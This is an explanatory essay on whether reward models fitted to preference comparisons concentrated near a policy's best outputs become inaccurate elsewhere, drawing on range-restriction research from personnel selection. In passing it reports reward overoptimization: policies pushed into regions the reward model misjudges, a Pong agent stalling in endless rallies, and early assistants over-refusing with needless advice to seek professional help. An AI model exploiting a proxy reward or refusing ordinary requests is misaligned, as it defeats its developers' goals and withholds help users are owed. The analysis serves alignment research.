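# Reward model accuracy outside the region where preference queries were concentrated

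## What does a reward model learn from preference queries, and where are the queries spent?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a second or two of a simulated robot's movement. Developers fit it to human judgements of which of two behaviours is better, then use its scores to train a second model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Developers of chat models later adopted the method, and a recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026),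 treats it as a central framework for fitting language models to human preferences.

Comparisons cost money, so developers limit how many they collect and often use them on the best behaviour their current system can produce. Employers have a similar problem, because they see job performance only for the people they hired. Personnel psychologists have studied for a century what can be inferred from such a sample about everyone else. They call the difficulty range restriction, meaning that scores vary less in the sample than in the population of interest. Whether their results apply to reward models depends on what a reward model learns from a comparison and which behaviours the comparisons cover.

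### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For chat models, developers usually start with a pretrained language model and first fine-tune it on answers that people wrote.

The policy then generates two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller says which is better. Each request for a comparison is a preference query. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a typical query took three to five seconds to answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and chose between two replies at every turn.

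Developers fit the reward model to these choices. In language applications, it is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. The true reward is the quality that the labeller judges, and the proxy reward is the reward model's estimate of it. Training uses only the proxy reward. Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

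As a safeguard, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty:

total reward = proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the policy before this training began. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, which can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of score. They suspected that it might be "wholly unnecessary".

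Some developers stop after one round. Others repeat the process because the optimised policy produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the repeated process. In each round, the policy from the previous round generates new pairs of responses, labellers compare them (the paper's experiments used a larger reward model as the labeller), and the developer fits a new reward model and uses it to train a new policy. The developer must also choose whether to discard the old comparisons, pool them with the new ones, or keep a sample from every round.

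### What one comparison teaches

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

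To fit the scores, developers minimise the average, over all n comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

In the example, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. To reduce the sum, fitting widens the gap between the scores of A and B in the first case and narrows it in the second. A region of behaviour with no comparisons adds nothing to the sum, so the loss does not directly affect the scores there.

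Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards. They also consider a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. In that case, a comparison carries information about a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. If every pair shown to labellers consists of two equally polite answers, one more thorough than the other, the labels provide information about the weight on thoroughness but none about the weight on politeness. A reward model that scored rudeness highly would fit these data as well as one that scored it low.

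That last step is an inference from the algebra. Real reward models are large networks with pretrained features, and a network trained on a great deal of human text may well rank a rude answer below a polite one without any labels about politeness. Only experiments can show how often pretraining fills such gaps correctly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as optimisation targets rather than accurate representations of human values, and the algebra gives one reason for that caution.

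### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Calibration is how closely predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the pairs where a well-calibrated model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, labellers prefer that response in about 70%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, treats accuracy and calibration as complementary. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

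A reward model can have high accuracy and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a 99% chance in each of 100 pairs and is right on 80. Its accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is 0.19. A second model that gives its favoured response a 55% chance every time and is right on 55 pairs is perfectly calibrated, but barely more accurate than chance. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes the limiting case, a predictor that returns the dataset average for every input and so has a calibration error of zero. Rescaling the scores can just as easily make a model badly calibrated without changing its accuracy. Multiplying every score by five preserves the ordering of responses but raises the earlier 73% prediction to 99.3%.

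On public benchmarks, more accurate reward models also tend to be better calibrated. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most items involve picking the best of four responses. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small error can ruin an otherwise good answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that across three models on the older RewardBench, accuracy rises from 70% to 81% to 91%, while calibration error, computed over coarse quality tiers, falls from 27% to 11% to 5%.

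A reward model's accuracy is an average over a particular set of pairs, and the choice of pairs can change it a lot. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs in which they had rated one response significantly better, but on 55% of those in which they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons from successively stronger sources and got accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67%. They took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

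Differences in pair difficulty complicate any test for a reward model's weak spots. A model could have high accuracy far from the queried region (the part of the space of responses from which most queries came) only because one response in each pair there is clearly better, and low accuracy inside it because the paired responses are close in quality. A fair comparison requires pairs of similar difficulty in both regions.

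### Three meanings of "near the frontier"

The performance frontier is the set of best responses or behaviours currently available. Querying near it can mean querying responses that have high true reward, that have high proxy reward, or that the current policy is likely to produce. These groups often overlap, and they overlap a good deal in a healthy training run, but they can also differ.

A response can earn a high proxy reward without a high true reward. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a hand-written question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and seemed well sourced, but got the number of electors wrong. The honest answer was labelled as better, but the reward models scored the wrong one much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward models had learned only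 from machine-generated text, while a researcher had written the misleading answer.

Meta's team drew up to 100 responses per prompt from a chat model and recorded the highest and the median proxy reward. The highest kept rising as they drew more responses, while the median stayed flat. The best of 100 responses may get a very high score from the reward model, but the chat model rarely produces anything like it.

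Clips that a policy is likely to produce can still have low true reward. At the start of training, Christiano and colleagues drew clips from a randomly initialised policy. Those clips were typical of the policy but showed poor behaviour, so queries that follow the policy at that stage cover the bottom of the range of true reward.

The meanings also shift as training proceeds. A response with a high proxy reward and a low true reward may be very improbable at first, but optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable. This seems to have happened in a live product at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat. By the reward model's scores, successful versions typically beat their predecessors in 50% to 65% of comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal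 testing, and when real users tried it, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. Engagement differs from an annotator's judgement, so the proxy diverged from the company's goal but perhaps not from the true reward as defined above. The gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts does support their conclusion.

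### How the queries become concentrated

Developers sometimes deliberately choose strong responses for people to compare. Bai and colleagues generated several responses at a time, most often 16, used an earlier reward model to pick the best, and showed those to crowdworkers. They collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons this way, compared with 44,000 without this selection. Selection concentrates queries where the proxy reward is high, so the quality of the selected responses depends on the accuracy of the reward model used to pick them.

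Queries can become concentrated even when pairs are chosen at random, because the clips come from what the current policy is likely to produce. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop in which the current policy supplies every clip and the algorithm picks pairs at random. As the policy improves, it stops producing bad behaviour, so new queries no longer cover it. Large developers have also drawn queries from the current policy. For Llama 2, Meta collected new comparisons every week from the latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on new kinds of output. Nie and colleagues likewise sample data "around our current position".

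Keeping older comparisons makes the final dataset less lopsided. Christiano and colleagues kept every comparison and halved the query rate each time the elapsed training time doubled. Each doubling therefore received about the same number of queries, so early, clumsy behaviour stayed well covered. Bai and colleagues added 22,000 comparisons from their most advanced policies to the two earlier batches, so the newest comparisons make up about a fifth of the helpfulness data. A developer who followed the first of Wolf and colleagues' options and discarded the older rounds would have a far narrower dataset.

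The failures in these early projects mostly occurred because the comparisons covered low-quality behavior and the policy then improved beyond it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke their model and choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained little information about what a very good reply to a harmful request would look like. Early policies from that project answered even mildly sensitive questions with the same exaggerated advice to seek professional help.

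Querying near the frontier fixes that, but may leave the reward model less reliable elsewhere. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of comparisons and uses most of them near the frontier, in any of the three senses. Does the resulting reward model have lower pairwise accuracy or worse calibration on pairs outside the queried region, at equal difficulty, than one fitted to the same number of comparisons spread more widely? If so, can a policy trained on that reward model learn to produce the responses it scores inaccurately, so that the errors lower true reward?

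## What does personnel selection show about validity measured on a selected group?

In 1943 US Army Air Forces psychologists tested more than a thousand volunteers for pilot training in the usual way, and the men then went into flight training whatever their scores. The aim was to find out how the men normally rejected would have performed. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, describes the study, and Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, uses it to show how selection affects a correlation.

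Ordinary applicants had to pass two screens. A qualifying examination turned away between a quarter and a half of them, depending on the date. Those who passed took a battery of paper and apparatus tests, and the psychologists combined the results into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9. Men below a minimum stanine could not train, so the psychologists had no training records for the kind of man their tests rejected. The minimum rose as the war went on, until about 70% of the new trainees who took the battery failed to qualify for any aircrew job. The psychologists had formulas for estimating what the missing records would have shown, but they wanted to check the formulas' assumptions, and they expected real outcomes to persuade laymen better than calculations would.

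About ten examining boards around the country recruited the men. The boards offered applicants a chance to skip a preliminary college course and start flying sooner, and accepted any volunteer aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination and had no criminal record. Of the 1,311 recruits, 42% had scored below the pass mark on the qualifying examination. The men trained alongside ordinary cadets, and their service records omitted their stanines, so instructors could not treat low scorers differently. Another 159 men dropped out before pilot training began, many probably for medical reasons, and DuBois found no sign that these losses biased the results. Men eager to skip the college course may have differed a little from other applicants.

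Only a fifth of the group graduated. None of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 did, and only 16 of the 291 with a stanine of 2 or 3. Of the 98 men with a stanine of 8 or 9 (including a bonus for flying experience), just 15 failed because of poor flying or fear, or left at their own request. The qualifying examination was sometimes wrong too, since 45 of the 520 men who had failed it graduated. In normal times the Air Forces would have turned those 45 away and never learned that they could fly.

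### The full group and the qualified group

In personnel selection, a test's validity is the correlation between scores on it and later performance. Here performance was recorded only as graduation or failure, so the psychologists used a biserial correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be if graduation depended on a continuous, normally distributed scale of flying performance. DuBois gives a validity of about .66 for the pilot stanine over the whole course of training.

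Thorndike then compared 1,036 of these men with the 136 among them who would have met the standards at the end of the war, which were a pass on the qualifying examination and a stanine of at least 7.

| Test | Validity, full group (1,036) | Validity, qualified group (136) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical principles | .44 | .03 |
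| Complex coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger dexterity | .18 | .00 |

A psychologist with data on only the qualified men would have called the stanine a weak predictor and dropped the coordination test as useless. Both conclusions would have been wrong for the applicants the tests were meant to sort. Thorndike warns that 136 men are too few to fix the exact values, but the drop in the stanine's validity is far too large to be chance.

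### Why the correlation falls

The qualified men all had high stanines, so differences in stanine could explain little of the difference in how they flew. Selection had removed most of the variation in stanine, but instruction, motivation, luck and everything else the tests missed still varied about as much as before. This lowered the correlation between stanine and flying performance, which depends on the relative size of these two sources of variation.

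To see the size of the effect, suppose that test scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 among applicants and that their correlation is .50. Each extra point on the test then goes with half a point of performance on average. The test accounts for .50², or .25, of the variance in performance, and other factors account for the remaining .75. Now suppose the employer hires only high scorers, so that the standard deviation of scores among employees is .50. Hiring the top 30% of a normally distributed pool has almost exactly this effect. An extra point on the test still goes with half a point of performance, but the variance of scores is now .50², or .25, so the test accounts for only .50² × .25 = .0625 of variance in performance. Other factors still contribute .75, which makes the total .8125. The correlation among employees is therefore the square root of .0625/.8125, or about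 .28.

In general, if r is the correlation among applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among applicants:

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To estimate validity among applicants, psychologists run the formula backwards, with r now standing for the correlation in the selected group:

corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

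Putting in .277 and u = .50 gives back .50. Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, and nobody in the later disputes questions it.

Range restriction therefore normally makes a test look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the worry about reward models. In the example, the correlation is lower in the selected group, but the test predicts performance with the same typical error in both groups because the slope and the unexplained variance are the same.

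The pilot data allow a rough check of the formula. Stanines had a standard deviation of about 2 in the full group. Among men who all scored 7, 8 or 9, it cannot have been much more than .75, which makes u roughly .375. From a validity of .64, the formula then predicts about .30 in the qualified group, but Thorndike measured .18. Applied in the other direction, the formula corrects .18 to about .44, which is much closer to .64 but still well short of it. With 136 men, the measured correlation could easily be off by .1 by chance, and the correction magnifies any such error.

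Thorndike also reports corrected figures for ordinary cadets. Across 20 classes in primary pilot training, totaling about 137,000 men, the median validity of the stanine was .41 before correction and .52 after. Correction raised it from .43 to .61 for navigators and from .24 to .28 for bombardiers. A second method, which fitted a line to the pass rates at each stanine, gave .50 for pilots, .59 for navigators and .32 for bombardiers. The similar results support the arithmetic, but both methods assume that the trend among the men who trained continues among those who did not.

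### What the correction assumes

The formula assumes that, across the whole applicant pool, performance rises linearly with test scores and the scatter around that line is the same at every score. An employer can check both assumptions among the people it hired, but not among the rest, because it has no performance data for them.

Suppose a firm hires everyone who scores above the average applicant. Among those people, each standard deviation on the test adds half a point of performance, with the same scatter as in the earlier example. The validity among employees is .33 and u is .60, so the formula gives .50 for all applicants. Whether that is right depends on what happens below the cut-off:

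| Relation below the cut-off | Validity among employees | Corrected validity | True validity among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slope as above | .33 | .50 | .50 |
| Twice as steep | .33 | .50 | .65 |
| Flat: lower scores make no difference | .33 | .50 | .27 |
| Reversed: lower scores go with better performance | .33 | .50 | .00 |

The firm's records would be identical in all four cases. If the relation is flat below the cut-off, even the uncorrected figure is too high, and the correction makes the error worse. A flat stretch is easy to imagine, though a reversed relation is far-fetched for most jobs. A vocabulary test might separate good editors from excellent ones, while everyone below some score is equally unable to do the work.

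Uneven scatter can cause the same kind of error. If the line stays straight but performance varies more among low scorers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 around the line instead of .87, the true validity is .38, but the formula still gives .50.

For the pilots, at least, the graduation rate kept falling steadily as stanines dropped below the cut-off, and it reached zero at the bottom. The Air Forces knew this only because they had trained men whom they would normally have rejected.

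A pass-or-fail outcome adds another difficulty, because the assumptions behind a biserial correlation cannot hold both before and after selection. Thorndike describes a test of how much this matters. On artificial data with a true validity of .50, the corrected values were consistently too low. The error reached 20% in the most extreme case, where the stanine had disqualified 60% of applicants and 90% of the full population would have graduated. The value of u was also uncertain, because the psychologists generally assumed a standard deviation for the unselected population. The real one was sometimes smaller, which would have made the corrections too large.

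### Direct and indirect selection

The formula above applies to direct selection, in which the employer chooses people by their scores on the test under study. Often the employer chooses them by something else, such as an interview or an overall impression, and a psychologist later studies how well a test predicts their performance. Selection on that test is then indirect, and its scores vary less among employees than among applicants only to the extent that they correlate with whatever the employer used.

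Both direct and indirect selection occurred in the Air Forces. Selection was direct for the pilot stanine but indirect for each test within it, and Thorndike says the indirect cases were more frequent and more critical. In DuBois's figures, the general information test, which correlated .63 with the qualifying examination, had a validity of .46 in the full group and .35 among men who passed the examination. A test of rudder control, which correlated only .22 with the examination, had a validity of .40 in both groups.

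The formula for indirect selection needs more information. If x is the test, y is performance, and z is whatever the employer selected on:

restricted r(xy) = [r(xy) − k × r(xz) × r(yz)] / √([1 − k × r(xz)²] × [1 − k × r(yz)²])

Here k is 1 − u², with u measured on z. For example, a test has a validity of .50 among applicants, but the employer ignores it and hires roughly the top 30% on interview ratings. This makes u .50 for the ratings and k .75. If the ratings correlate .50 with both the test and performance, the test's validity among employees is .38. It would have been .28 if the employer had selected directly on the test with the same u.

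In this example, the standard deviation of test scores among employees is still .90 of its value among applicants. Putting u = .90 into the simple formula would correct the validity from .38 to only .42, when the true value is .50. The correction is too small because the interviewers' ratings also reflected qualities that matter for performance and that the test does not measure. If the ratings had predicted performance only because they partly reflected what the test measures, they would have correlated .25 with performance. The test's validity among employees would then have been .46, and the simple formula would have recovered .50 exactly. The spread of test scores narrows equally in both cases, so it does not show by itself how much selection has lowered the observed validity.

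### The dispute over past corrections

For decades, psychologists estimated validity using corrected averages from meta-analyses. The best-known summary, by Schmidt and Hunter in 1998, estimated the validity of general cognitive ability tests at .51, which placed them among the best predictors of job performance. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that corrections for range restriction had often been much too large, and they lowered the estimated average validity of many selection methods by .10 to .20.

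Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain the argument in less technical terms. Correcting a study requires the spread of scores among both applicants and employees, but few studies report both. Meta-analysts therefore took the average u from the studies that did and applied it to all the others. The studies that reported both were predictive, meaning researchers tested applicants and measured their performance later. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent, meaning researchers tested people already in the job. Employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so selection was indirect and, Sackett and colleagues argue, usually had little effect on the spread of scores.

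Suppose a concurrent study finds a correlation of .30 and the true u is .95. The simple formula corrects this to .31. With a u of .60 borrowed from predictive studies, it gives .46.

Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for estimating u, a rule they call the "principle of conservative estimation". The table below shows some of their revised figures. Both columns also include a correction for unreliable ratings of job performance.

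| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Life-history questionnaires with scoring derived from data | .35 | .38 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |

Newer data account for some of the changes, so the gaps between the columns do not measure overcorrection alone. Validities also vary a lot around the averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated validities runs from .18 to .66. The revision matters less when employers combine methods. Across all combinations of five common methods that Sackett and colleagues examined, average validity fell only from .51 to .47.

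They report that many practitioners were relieved because the lower figures matched what they had found in their own firms. This match is weak evidence for the revision. Most firms can study only people they have hired, so their uncorrected results would be low whether or not the revision is right.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the claim that indirect selection usually has little effect. They argue that the basis for hiring could plausibly correlate as high as .90 with the test under study, and they cite several studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer. In the earlier example, raising the correlation between ratings and test from .50 to .90 would cut the test's standard deviation among employees from 90% to 63% of its value among applicants. They also say that Case IV, the correction method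 behind Sackett's calculations, understates the loss of validity. Case IV assumes that whatever the employer selected on relates to performance only through what the test measures. If interviewers also notice useful qualities the test doesn't measure, the loss can be larger, as with the drop from .50 to .38 above.

In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. Their objection concerns meta-analyses, where the original studies often do not report how the employees were hired. They accept that the conditions Oh and colleagues describe would restrict the range substantially, but consider them uncommon. They say a correlation above .70 combined with a hiring rate of 10% or less would have a meaningful effect, but find it implausible that the average study had both.

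Other critics reply that the information is sometimes available. The US Employment Service published standard deviations for each sample in its large set of aptitude-test studies, which can be compared with the spread in the working population. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the restriction because applicants for a particular job are more alike than workers in general, but Sackett and Ostgaard (1994) estimated the difference at only about 10% on average. The critics also cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar uncorrected validities. If selection had narrowed the range much more in predictive studies, their correlations would probably be lower. However, this comparison is imperfect because applicants and existing employees may also differ in how hard they try on a test or how much they fake.

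Sackett and colleagues are right that a value of u taken from one kind of study needs some justification before anyone applies it to another kind. But making no correction amounts to assuming that u is 1, and that needs justification too. Neither side disputes that a validity estimate from a restricted sample is too low. Sackett's group accepts this in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*.

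The disagreement is sharpest over cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Griebe and co-workers of 113 studies from this century, which found an average validity of .16 before correction and .23 after. They suggest that manufacturing jobs now matter less and teamwork more. Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh and colleagues (2025) defend continued use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) uses simulations to argue that conservative estimates bias comparisons between selection methods. It recommends thoughtful corrections for every method, with sensitivity analyses to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

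The estimated validity of cognitive ability tests depends considerably on the correction for range restriction. The revised figure of .31 includes no such correction. The simple formula would raise it to .34 if u were .90, and to .42 if u were .70, which some critics regard as typical for cognitive tests. The corrected figure would be higher still if employers had also selected on useful qualities that the tests do not measure.

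## How much of the personnel result carries over to reward models?

Range restriction can make a reward model look worse than it is, just as it does a hiring test, if a developer tests the model only on a policy's best responses. The two situations match up roughly as follows:

| Personnel selection | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Test score | Proxy reward |
| Job performance | True reward |
| Hired staff | Queried responses |
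| Applicants | Responses that later policies may produce |
| Validity | Pairwise accuracy |

The distinction between direct and indirect selection also applies to reward models. Bai and colleagues used an earlier reward model to choose responses for labellers, which is close to selecting people by their test scores. A developer who queries whatever the current policy tends to produce selects indirectly, because the proxy reward affects which responses are queried only by influencing what the policy produces.

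The comparison is weakest where it matches applicants to responses. Applicants exist before the employer tests anyone, whereas training on the proxy reward helps determine which responses a later policy will produce.

### Why accuracy falls on close pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are partly random. Labellers prefer the better of two responses about 88% of the time if the true rewards differ by 2, and about 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. Even a reward model identical to the true reward would agree with the labels only that often.

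The same ceiling applies to whole datasets. Suppose true reward is normally distributed in both sets, with a standard deviation of 2 across all responses and 0.5 across the excellent ones. On randomly drawn pairs, the true reward function would agree with about 83% of labels in the full set and 63% in the excellent set.

An imperfect reward model loses more agreement with labels than a perfect one when responses are closer in quality. Suppose its estimate of the gap between two responses has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, however good the responses are. It would correctly order 98% of pairs with a true gap of 2, but only 69% of pairs with a true gap of 0.5. Its agreement with labels would fall from 86% to 55%.

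Meta's helpfulness reward model showed a decline of this kind. Its safety reward model declined more steeply, from 94% accuracy on the clearest safety comparisons to 55% on the closest. *Llama 2* reports that annotators also agreed less when the responses were similar, so some of the decline comes from the labels.

When two responses are equally good, the ceiling on expected accuracy is 50%, and accuracy does not measure the quality of the reward model. The top reward models agree with 94% of labels on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, but *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that a model can do well on such tests and still give different scores to equally good responses. A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded for differences that labellers do not care about.

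### How much range restriction can explain

In 2022 Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They offer three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few very good responses to learn from, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Only the third is range restriction. The other two would make the reward model worse at judging strong responses even when the gap between them is large.

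Checking calibration could separate these explanations. When psychologists select people directly on a test, the correlation falls but the slope stays the same, provided the relation is linear. Likewise, if range restriction were the only cause, labellers would still prefer the higher-scoring of two excellent responses 73% of the time when the scores differed by 1. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data closely followed the logistic curve that gives this figure, but their result pools strong and weak responses. If accuracy among strong responses fell below the curve at the same score gap, range restriction could not be the only cause.

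*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) also compares equally narrow bands of quality at different levels. It covers summarisation metrics, which are formulas that score a machine-written summary against a human-written one. Peyrard had concluded in 2019 that such metrics disagree about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari and colleagues divided the summaries of each document into the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scoring range. On one dataset, the rank correlation between two common metrics, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, was .66 over the full range, but only .24 in the bottom third, .38 in the middle and .33 at the top. Other pairs of metrics also agreed much less within each third, with no consistent trend from bottom to top. The width of the band mattered more than its level. However, these figures measure whether metrics agree with each other,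 not whether they are accurate.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared metrics with human judgments of whole summarisation systems. It used Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of system pairs that the metric and the humans rank the same way minus the share they rank oppositely. On one dataset, BERTScore had a τ of .77 across all pairs (agreement on about 88% of them) but .42 across the fifth of pairs with the closest scores (about 71%). For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, τ was .45 on one dataset and .73 on the other, but only .08 and 0 respectively among systems less than half a point apart, a typical improvement in published papers.

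Researchers do not fit these metrics to the human judgments later used to evaluate them, so the metrics resemble an employer's fixed test. Deutsch and colleagues chose pairs of systems with similar scores, whatever the systems' quality. The similarity of the scores could explain the entire drop, and the result gives no evidence that metrics do worse on excellent systems. It is also imprecise, because in one dataset of 16 systems the closest fifth contained only 24 of the 120 pairs. The human rankings were noisy too, and correlated at no more than about .85 when the researchers recomputed them from different samples of documents.

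Similarity in quality between two responses can lower accuracy to 50% but not below it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports accuracies of 40% to 49% for scores based on lists of criteria when both responses came from a stronger model. Range restriction alone cannot explain those figures, though tied scores might if they were counted as errors.

### A fixed test and a fitted score

An employer who validates a typing test only on its staff learns less about the test than it would from all applicants. But hiring doesn't change the test or how well it would rank the rejected applicants. Developers use queried responses to fit a reward model as well as to validate it, so the choice of which responses to query can change the model's scores.

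Personnel psychologists face this problem when they use data to decide how much each test should count. A psychologist who weighted the pilot tests by their validity among Thorndike's qualified men would have given the coordination test almost no weight. Using the resulting formula on every new applicant would have made pilot selection worse.

Selection can affect a reward model even with unlimited data. Munos, Valko and colleagues point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. No three scores can fit all these figures. If the developer compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores imply that A beats C 99% of the time. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, the fitted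 scores imply a figure close to 60%.

Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions would not depend on how often each pair appeared, but with limited data they still could. In the example, the problem arises because the preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, but concentrated queries can also cause problems when the preferences fit it exactly.

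### When every queried response is correct

Suppose the true reward of an answer is

r = 3c + s

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s measures style on a scale from 0 to 1. The current policy is good enough that every queried answer is correct. When labellers compare two of its answers, the difference in true reward is

(3 × 1 + s₁) − (3 × 1 + s₂) = s₁ − s₂

Correctness cancels out, as politeness did in the earlier example. The labels can show that style has a weight of 1, but not what weight correctness has.

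Now a later policy produces a wrong, stylish answer (s = 0.9) where a correct, plain one (s = 0.2) was possible. The true rewards are 0.9 and 3.2, so labellers would prefer the correct answer 91% of the time. The reward model's prediction depends on the weight that the data left open:

| Weight on correctness | Stylish over plain, both correct | Correct and plain over wrong and stylish |
|---|---|---|
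| 3 (the truth) | 67% | 91% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| −1 | 67% | 15% |

No test on the queried region could tell these four reward models apart, because they make identical predictions there.

Fitting can naturally produce a weight of zero. If the weight starts at zero, the data never move it, and a penalty on large weights would pull any other starting value towards zero. Li and Xu (2026) prove in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that setting undetermined combinations of weights to zero doesn't change the predicted probability for any queried pair. This choice gives the fitting problem a unique solution but provides no information about the true weights.

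The usual correction for range restriction does not help either. When the weight on correctness is zero, the proxy reward is s. Among the queried answers, it correlates perfectly with true reward, and the correction formula leaves a correlation of 1 unchanged no matter how narrow the range is. Suppose that half of all possible answers are correct and that style is spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of correctness. The correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible answers is then only .19. Selection therefore makes a poor reward model look perfect, which is the opposite of its effect in the pilot data, where it made a good test look poor.

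The example is extreme because no queried answer is wrong. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons paired a correct answer with an equally stylish wrong one, the estimated weight on correctness would typically be within about 0.5 of the true value of 3. With only 10 such comparisons, labellers would have about a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer every time. The fitted weight would then grow without limit unless the developer penalised large weights.

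In a model with two features, then, a small share of varied comparisons helps a lot. Real reward models have many more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a network the size of LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A developer cannot easily tell which combinations of these features barely vary among the queried responses.

### Why comparisons within groups leave a gap

Suppose the developer notices the problem and also collects comparisons between wrong answers. Labellers now compare correct answers with correct answers and wrong answers with wrong answers, but never a correct answer with a wrong one. Adding 10 to the score of every wrong answer would leave the differences within each group unchanged, so the fitting loss would stay the same. The labels can determine the ranking within each group, but not the gap between the groups.

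Statisticians represent such data as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that labellers have compared. The graph is connected if a chain of comparisons links any response to any other. If every response has its own free score, the comparisons determine the scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, only when the graph is connected. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) describes this as a classical result.

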